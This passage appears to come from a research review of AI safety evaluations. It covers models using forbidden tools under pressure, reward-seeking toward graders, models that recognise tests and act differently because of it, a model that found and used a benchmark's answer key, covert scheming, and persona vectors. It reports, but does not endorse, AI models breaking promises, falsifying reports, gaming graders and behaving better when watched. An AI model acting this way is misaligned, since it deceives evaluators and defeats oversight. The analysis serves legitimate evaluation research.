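| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure greatly weakens safety training, but a model that goes through all the stages also has 13 times as many opportunities to fail. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at every stage, whatever the messages said, it would fail at least once in 46.5% of scenarios (1 − 0.953¹³), which is almost exactly the reported figure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives only 39%, about half of what the study found, so extra opportunities alone can't explain Gemini's result.

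Many models used the forbidden tool immediately after a new message, and for GPT-4o this accounted for over 90% of its failures. This timing is consistent with pressure causing the failures. But GPT-4o often gave up on a task, and each new message got it working again, so neutral reminders might also have led it to use the tool. Sending the same number of neutral messages would show how much of the rise in forbidden tool use is due to pressure.

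The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret. In one scenario, the researchers replaced a name about forcing an escalation of privileges with one about enabling direct access to logs, but left the tool's function and the warnings about its consequences unchanged. Across all scenarios, such changes raised o4-mini's failure rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. Its low rate with the original names therefore depended heavily on their alarming wording. That rate would be a poor guide to its behaviour with real software, because designers rarely give dangerous functions alarming names.

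Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures, because when asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of scenarios that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool. This is another case where a model's answers about conduct don't match its conduct, but the mismatch doesn't show why a model breaks the rule. It might give too much weight to finishing the task, obey the most recent or most senior person who wrote to it, or expect a reward for finishing.

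### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The last of these motives could plausibly come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

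Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe rather than by stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, which a model may disbelieve or take for a test. When they tried such a prompt with GPT-5.5, the model treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preferred style.

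Researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as if certain claims were true. The documents describe what a grader, users or company leaders prefer, but never how an AI system responds, so the models can't simply copy behaviour from them. At first, the claims were about harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

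Teaching a model about one party's preferences was not enough to show whose preferences drove its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model disposed to please users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore taught one copy of a model that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and taught another copy the reverse. If both copies tend to use whichever style they were taught the grader prefers, the grader has more influence on them than users do.

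The researchers checked the method on three model organisms, models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suggest that the training had worked poorly on this model, since the original model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

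A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had also noticed that the training had a weaker effect on this model.

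The researchers then examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool.

| What the documents claimed | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
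|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the two preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it can't have been driven only by a desire to finish tasks. It also wasn't simply obeying its developers, because it acted against their supposed wishes in both conditions. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

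In the programming-style experiments, the grader's influence grew during training, while the effects of conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the late version had just been better at absorbing the documents, its behaviour should also have become more sensitive to these other conflicts. This is strong evidence that the training run made the model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, although it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also doesn't measure the o3 that OpenAI released.

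The method has its own weakness, because training on the documents produces a new model. The researchers assume that the training changes only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because they had to revise the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no preference for the grader, it might have none, or it might not have recalled what the documents said.

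Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, because a model might think about graders while programming but not in ordinary conversation. Even within that range, their experiment does not distinguish between two motives. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. A model with either motive would break the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but the two could behave very differently once no grader could affect them.

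## When models recognise that they are being tested

Some models in the staged scenarios wrote that they might be in a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model puts it into words. The term means only that the model in some way distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and doesn't imply consciousness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

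### Why more runs don't help

Suppose a model never sabotages a task that it recognises as a test, but sabotages 20% of the tasks that it takes for real work (invented figures). If it recognises every test, the tester will see no sabotage, however many runs there are. If it recognises 90% of tests, the tester will see sabotage in about 2% of runs. With 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 3%. More runs would narrow the interval around 2%, which is far below the rate in real work.

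If the model recognises a share q of the test runs, then

test rate = q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Only the last rate indicates how the model behaves in ordinary use. A tester who knew which runs the model had recognised as tests could discard them and estimate that rate from the remaining 100. Those runs might be unusual in other ways, but they would still provide some information about what the model does when it does not recognise a test.

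Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes awareness of a simulation from awareness of an evaluation. A model that takes a computer network for a simulation may break rules because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so the test overstates its misconduct. The test may instead understate misconduct if the model realises that its conduct is being checked and behaves better than usual. Most of the models investigated considered, in a majority of samples, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra wrote that the services were real more often than that they were simulated.

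Awareness of a test distorts a result only if the model detects the test and acts differently because of it, whether or not it mentions the test. Researchers need to measure detecting, mentioning and acting separately, because a model can do one without the others.

### Detecting a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models 500 chat transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant raised scores by 0.05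 to 0.17 within a model family, but a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07.

Much of this skill was sensitivity to format. Test questions often look like exam questions and real requests seldom do, so a model can tell them apart without working out what a conversation is for. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which benchmark-style and casual formats each appeared in both evaluation and ordinary contexts. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. A model that relies on format might mistake a student's multiple-choice homework for a test and fail to recognise a realistic staged scenario as one.

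These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and most are several generations old. Joe Needham and colleagues, who assembled the transcripts, found that frontier models classified them well above chance. But classifying a transcript on request doesn't show that a model would notice the test while working on the task.

### Mentioning it

Developers usually measure awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This count can fall while detection improves. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute:

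| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The bottom row alone would suggest that the newer model was less aware of tests. The top row doesn't directly measure awareness during the task, since the question may prompt the model to consider for the first time that it is being tested. But it does show that we can't infer a low rate of recognition from a low rate of mentions. This matters for scenarios like the blackmail one, where *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed.

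Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models said about being tested with a signal in their activations. They found the direction in which a model's activations shift when "You are talking to a real user" is replaced with "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along that direction. At the best layer, this signal separated real conversations from honesty-test items with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But across 1,000 test items, its correlation with the models' stated awareness of being tested stayed below 0.19.

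Heidari and colleagues conclude that what models represent does not match what they state. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. When 6% of replies mention a test, even a signal that ranked all of those replies at the top would have a rank correlation of only about 0.41 with the mentions. Random directions also did better than the chosen one in four of the six models. The chosen direction may therefore track a general difference between chats and test items rather than whether the model recognised a particular item as a test.

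### Acting on it

The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to tell it that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied five forecasts, such as whether the chance of success was high or low, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

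The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. Without it, 17 models' answers depended most on the chance of success and three models' on civilian casualties. With it, 12 models' answers depended most on civilian casualties. This was mainly because the chance of success and public support mattered less; there was only weak evidence that casualties mattered more. A tester who announced the purpose of this test would have got both the level and the apparent reasons wrong.

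The sentence told the models that they were being tested, though, so they didn't have to recognise it themselves. It also named human values, which hinted at the desired answer. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A control prompt that asked for respect for human values without mentioning a test would show how much of the drop comes from the hint.

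Nayan and colleagues' results show why such controls matter. On average across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Because compliance fell after both of these opposite claims, the first drop is poor evidence that the models were behaving well for the grader. In the same study, models that were better at classifying transcripts changed their answers less when the framing of a harmful request changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). The other 14 correlations among the six awareness-related measures were not significant, so a high detection score does not mean that a model's conduct depends on detection.

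Other researchers intervene on awareness directly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited the weights of three models to make reasoning about tests more or less common. They then asked for harmful documents, such as a forged transcript from a real university, and recorded how often the models complied:

| Model | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
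|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Awareness seems to have reduced harmful compliance in Qwen3 and increased it in the other two models. Those two may have complied more because a forged document matters less if the request is only an exercise. The edits may also have changed more than awareness, since both raised Qwen3's compliance, though one did so only slightly. Testing an equally large edit in a random direction would help to rule out general damage. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change on two other sets of harmful requests, where a language model judged the replies.

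In studies of frontier models, awareness of being tested more consistently appears to suppress misconduct. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two such studies. OpenAI and Apollo Research removed reasoning about the test from models' written thoughts, and Anthropic suppressed related activations inside a model. Misbehaviour rose in both cases. By contrast, Amelie Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, added or removed statements of awareness in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

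The difference may arise because a model can still recognise a test after the sentence mentioning it is deleted. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test and let the model continue. In 66% of the continuations, the model still mentioned the same kind of test. Removing the sentence from such a model's reasoning changes little because the prompt and the remaining reasoning lead the model to the same idea. Earlier work had found that in another model, Kimi K2.5, the sentence itself caused the change in compliance.

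A model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri sampled 500 replies to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made Qwen3-32B mention a test. The model refused in 35% of replies that didn't mention a test, 43% of those where it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% of those where it thought the user was testing its safety. The requests themselves could explain part of this pattern, since the most blatantly harmful ones may prompt both refusals and thoughts about safety tests. But among replies to the same request, the model still complied 32 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability than when it suspected a test of safety.

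They also inserted sentences of each kind into reasoning that had contained neither, and compliance changed. Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change, so the experiment supports the claim that these sentences affect compliance, but not a claim about which kind makes the model safer. Grouping both kinds together could make the effect of awareness look small even if each kind had a substantial effect.

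### A correlation in robot tasks

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks where a harmless-sounding instruction to a robot leads to harm, such as putting down a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The settings ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. For each of the three open-weight models, episodes were less often unsafe when the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of these episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others.

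Alt notes that if this pattern holds more generally, evaluations in simulation will underestimate the danger of real robots. This follows only if suspicion caused the safer behaviour, and the type of episode could explain at least some of the difference. Models voiced suspicion in 19% of single-answer episodes but only 6% of continuous-control episodes, and across all six models the single-answer episodes were also less often unsafe (21% against 43%).

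Each open-weight model had 440 hazardous single-answer episodes and 220 with continuous control. If suspicion had no effect within either type of episode, these counts and the rates above would give unsafe behaviour in about 24% of episodes with suspicion and 29% of those without (the match with DeepSeek's 24% is a coincidence). DeepSeek's unsafe rate rose unusually steeply, from 2% in the first chat setting to 80% in the simulator, so the setting could account for a larger gap in its case. Comparing episodes of the same task in the same setting would remove this problem, but not differences in the reasoning itself. A model that thinks for longer may be more likely both to notice a hazard and to wonder about a test.

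One of Alt's examples also goes against the general pattern. DeepSeek suspected that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluator wanted it to follow the instruction, and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

### Model organisms with a known answer

A method for detecting unstated awareness is hard to check, because nobody knows which prompts an ordinary model has recognised as tests. Model organisms are meant to provide that information. Tim Hua and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to add type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data it handles) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Type hints are harmless and easy to count.

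In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used model organisms of this kind to examine whether models still behave differently in tests when their reasoning no longer mentions testing. After the researchers removed all detected mentions of testing from the reasoning, one organism still used type hints 7% more in evaluation-like contexts, and a smaller one used them 65.3% more. A model can therefore act on a test without mentioning it. But these models had been trained to associate tests with type hints, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary models behave this way.

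Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect, for each prompt, whether a model judged that it was in an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its reply whenever it made that judgement, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using three families of methods that they had built on the original model, which had not been trained to use the symbol. The best version in each family had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to chance on one of the sets. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the best of many versions.

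What we can conclude about the methods from this depends on whether the symbol marks recognition of a test. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%. Telling it that it wasn't brought the frequency below 1% on every set of prompts. This is good evidence that explicit statements about testing affect how often the symbol appears. Without such statements, it appeared on 99.7% of MMLU exam questions, but on 14.8% of real users' conversations and 5.0% of HarmBench requests. In practice, it mostly marks text that looks like an exam question. In one set of reasoning puzzles, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol almost perfectly (0.973).

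A detector could therefore miss the symbol and still pick up an ordinary model's suspicion during a safety test, or predict the symbol perfectly because it had learned to spot exam questions. The symbol was rare in two sets of agent tasks, even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so the organism is of little use for checking detectors on agents. Donnelly and colleagues consider their organism an easy case because its cues are conspicuous and the symbol is itself a way of signalling awareness. The poor results are a reason not to trust these detectors when they classify a model as unaware, but the results come from one organism and one training method.

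### Familiarity with a published scenario

A model may also respond unusually to a test because its training data included that test. This is different from recognising that it is being tested. A model that has learned how a published scenario usually continues could continue it that way without internally representing it as a test. A model could also recognise a new scenario as a test because the company in it has an implausible name and every email concerns the same secret.

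Familiarity with a scenario can shift results in either direction. Training on discussions of the blackmail scenario might teach a model that blackmail is the wrong response, or it might make blackmail the most likely next event in that story. General knowledge of testing can also affect results. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models that have learned how evaluations are designed may score as safer even when they never mention a test.

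To separate the two, a tester can write new scenarios that match the published one in meaning, length and apparent realism. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of runs on the published text and in 5% on the new versions (invented figures). Familiarity could explain this gap, but recognition could not, because all the versions look equally like tests. A model trained before the scenario was published can again serve as a control, in case something else about the published wording causes the gap. If the model instead behaves the same on all versions but differently when the tester makes them more realistic, recognition is the better explanation. Rewriting a scenario addresses only familiarity, so the model may recognise the new version as a test just as easily.

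The two can also combine. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred from the very specific questions that it was being evaluated, guessed which evaluation it was in, found the answer key and used it. It had to know of the benchmark, but didn't have to remember any answers.

### Narrowing the claim

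Vishwarupe and colleagues propose adjusting safety claims to the evidence about such effects. For a given behaviour, they define the Evaluation Differential as

ED = P(test) − P(use)

where P(test) is the average rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P(use) is its rate when the same tasks appear in contexts that resemble ordinary use. An average over both kinds of context can't reveal the difference. A model that behaves well in every test and badly everywhere else has the same average, if the two are equally common, as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

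One case in a test is enough to establish the claim "This model can blackmail someone without instructions", whatever the differential. A claim about frequency, such as "This model acts covertly in 5% of tasks", holds only for the test until someone has estimated the differential. A claim that the rate in use is below some limit may be false even if the test result was within the limit. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which is above the limit.

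An auditor would estimate the differential by rerunning the test tasks in contexts that resemble real use, then removing suspected cues one at a time to see which matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the idea to OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against scheming. The training reduced covert actions in tests but also made the models reason more about being tested, and covert actions rose when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. The narrower claim is that the training reduced covert actions under the test conditions, partly because the models were aware of being tested. The rate of covert actions with awareness suppressed doesn't estimate the rate in real use, because a staged scenario differs from ordinary work in many other ways.

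The proposal depends on who chooses the contexts that stand for ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose contexts that make the differential look small, and they want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks and specially built attack scenarios, may have no ordinary version to compare with. Vishwarupe and colleagues would label claims based on such tasks "undetermined".

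A harder problem is that the method needs a context that the model doesn't take for a test. If the model recognises the comparison as a test too, it will behave the same way in both contexts, and the differential will be close to zero when the model's awareness of being tested is most complete. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking whether people can tell the two kinds of context apart, but concede that a model may detect cues that people miss. Replayed real conversations are harder to recognise as tests and could serve as the comparison for some behaviours. Vishwarupe and colleagues examine three published incidents, none of which included a matched comparison with ordinary use, so they could restrict or suspend the original claims but could not quantify the differential.

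## What measurements inside the model add

Behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that respond identically for different reasons, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. Some researchers therefore look for traits in a model's activations. If a single internal signal made a model cautious about bets, medical advice and deleting files, testers would have some reason to expect caution in a situation they hadn't tested.

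### Finding and changing a trait direction

At each layer of a model, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common way to find the direction for a trait. Researchers collect replies in which the model shows the trait and replies in which it doesn't, and subtract the average activations:

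v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

To measure the trait in a new reply, they calculate how far its activations lie along v. To strengthen or weaken the trait, they add a multiple of v to the activations h while the model is writing, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. The researchers then score the text for the trait and check that it still makes sense.

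In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and others used this approach to find "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that adding these vectors causes the behaviour, and that system prompts, examples in the prompt and further training can all move a model along them. This suggests that a trait has the same internal cause under quite different conditions, which behavioural scores alone could not have shown.

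### Five traits in one small model

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the Big Five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They followed David Funder's view that persons, situations and behaviour have to be studied together. For each trait, a language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Each pair described opposite reactions to the same situation, such as organising one's tasks to meet a deadline or putting them off, so a difference in activations between the two sentences was unlikely to come from the topic.

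The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active "features" out of many thousands. They selected features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction, and steered the model with each. Psychologists checked 723 of these features and judged that only 138 changed the model's answers coherently and in line with the trait. One rejected feature was active in 88% of the sentences at one pole of conscientiousness and 10% at the other, but steering with it hardly changed the text. An internal signal can therefore correlate with a trait without causing it, and researchers have to intervene on the signal to test for causation.

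Zhang and colleagues chose one feature per trait and tested each feature on situations they hadn't used to find it. In each situation, a user asked for advice and the model chose between options that reflected a high or low level of the trait.

| Trait | High-trait choices, feature weakened | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
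| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness barely did, and at least 94% of the replies were usable. But steering can also make a model's replies unusable. When the researchers steered towards neuroticism with a simple difference of averages, only 14% of the replies were usable, though 93% of those were neurotic. In one unusable reply, the model kept repeating that it felt stuck.

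Full stops made up 86% of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations. But the feature was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious sentences and only 31 of their opposites, and rewording all the sentences made little difference, so it doesn't respond to punctuation alone. Zhang and colleagues think it responds to the meaning of the whole preceding clause. However, the conscientious reaction was usually also the more admirable one, so the feature may represent something broader, such as competence or approval.

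They also steered the model during a test of social abilities. Some scores rose and others fell, in patterns they consider typical of people with each trait. For example, strengthening extraversion raised artistic skill from 62% to 77% and lowered ethical competence from 46% to 36%. This is weaker evidence, because human personality research is broad enough to fit many patterns after the fact. The artistic skill scores are also consistent with a test of only 13 questions, in which the gain would be two more correct answers.

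The study shows that these features can cause trait-like advice in new situations. To show that the model itself has a trait, researchers would also have to measure how active the features are without steering and check whether that level stays similar across situations.

### Persona neurons that vary with the topic

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much these internal patterns depend on the situation. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to show a high or low level of each trait while answering questions on 30 topics. They counted a neuron (a single unit of the network) as a "persona neuron" for a topic if its probability of being active under the two prompts differed by more than 10 percentage points.

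In a plot of the patterns, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as different traits, and similar topics were close together. This looks like an internal counterpart of s(X), the response to the situation in the trait-state formula. The comparison may exaggerate the effect because it uses the largest distance between topics and a plot that discards most of the dimensions.

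Their steering results suggest a smaller role for the situation. For each new question, their method strengthens the neurons linked to the topics most similar to it. On a benchmark with varied situations, it scored 9.26 out of 10 for expressing the intended trait, compared with 9.09 for an earlier method that uses the same neurons for every topic. Most of the effect therefore didn't require information about the topic, although scores this close to the maximum could hide a larger difference.

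Both studies began with personalities that researchers had described or requested. The results show that a model can represent an anxious person and write like one, but not that it is anxious by default.

### The default Assistant in long conversations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, examined models' default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each model, they subtracted the average activations over all the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to its default character. Steering along this axis changed that character. When a prompt told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from,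 Qwen normally named its developer, but after steering away from the Assistant it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate case study, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

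The model's position on the axis seems to be mostly a reaction to the user's latest message, rather than the gradual slide that Lu and colleagues' term "persona drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore seems more like a state than a lasting change, although the latest message also reflects the conversation before it. In one case, a prompt made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, and it answered every unethical request. After several ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

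Characters assigned by a prompt can also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

A model's position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variance. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, but not which character it has adopted. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

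Lu and colleagues also kept Qwen's and Llama's activations from falling below their typical level on the axis. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a malicious persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis helps to cause harmless behaviour, although the researchers picked the best settings using these same tests. All three models are also much weaker than current frontier models, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the study.

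### Whose trait it is

A trait found in this way could belong to the weights, to the default Assistant or to the character a prompt assigns. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what happens when the character changes.

| If the trait belongs to | When a prompt assigns another character | A finding that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trait remains | A feature for validating the user's emotions is active under every persona tested |
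| The default Assistant | The trait weakens, and returns when the Assistant does | Qwen started refusing again after ordinary questions |
| The assigned character | That character's own trait appears, and does so again whenever the character returns | An "evil" persona prefers writing phishing emails |

The case for attributing a habit to the weights is strongest when no plausible character would have that habit. Marks and colleagues describe how Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its reasoning, answered "No" and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failed. If so, the habit of answering "No" would still come from the weights. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), the source of the finding in the first row of the table, the feature for emotional validation was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the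 Assistant and for four other personas. In stories, however, features for the Assistant's traits were active at most 2.2% of the time, so even emotional validation seems to depend on the model talking to a user.

Marks and colleagues argue that a model first learns to imitate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code without being asked also become hostile in unrelated conversations, since someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. It would also explain why the hostility doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because complying with a request isn't evidence that the character is malicious. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's behaviour. On a rival view, the underlying model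 has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them, so it could pass every test of the Assistant's character and still be dangerous.

Other experiments suggest that the preferences measured inside a model belong to the assigned character. *Where is the Mind?* describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for phishing emails when the model was the default Assistant, but high for phishing when it took on an evil persona. A tester who found this direction would therefore be measuring the current character's preferences rather than a fixed preference of the model.

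*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about helpful and dismissive characters. When told not to do something, one type of character mentioned bees and the other mentioned crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of the characters it resembled, but when a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more.

The evidence doesn't favour one answer for all traits. Any trait of a character is also a fact about the weights, because they produce certain behaviour when a prompt calls up that character. A tester can therefore avoid much of the dispute by saying which characters a claim covers and testing each of them. Testers who use internal measurements still need to check behaviour, since persona prompts in the questionnaire studies often changed models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour.

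### Whether internal findings can stand alone

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that much research on models' internals is too fragile to show what mental states a model has. They object to listing the features of a state such as belief, finding an internal representation with those features and concluding that the model has the state. To find a representation of truth, for example, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's activations.

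The researcher chooses a probe's labels, and these may not match what the probe detects. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" might pick up what experts widely believe, because truth and expert belief nearly always coincide in the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early probe of this kind, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't rule out states other than belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, where accepting means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Both states would guide what the lawyer writes, and a probe might pick up the same signal for either. Telling them apart requires changing the stakes and the evidence and observing the effects,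 because acceptance varies with the practical situation and belief shouldn't.

Friedman and Duede compare studying a model's internals alone to trying to understand flight by studying a single feather. They argue that researchers should first observe how a model behaves as its instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history vary, then use the results to decide what to look for inside. They don't reject internal research, but they doubt that it is the largest part of the answer.

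Behaviour alone often can't separate rival causes. Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, point out that researchers have complete access to a model's internals, which they never have with people. This access is useful when, for example, models trained on insecure code give hostile answers, which could have come from many separate bad habits or from one underlying change. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Weakening this feature suppressed the misaligned behaviour, which is much easier to explain if the answers had a common cause.

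Researchers with complete access to the numbers inside a model still have to work out what they mean. Wang and colleagues identified the feature as toxic from the texts that activated it and from what the model wrote when they changed it. Zhang and colleagues likewise had to observe the model's advice in new situations to learn whether their features affected it. Friedman and Duede are therefore right that internal findings need behavioural tests, but their objection is strongest against probes that only read activations. An experiment that changes the activations is itself a behavioural test, and it can show which of several possible causes affects the behaviour.

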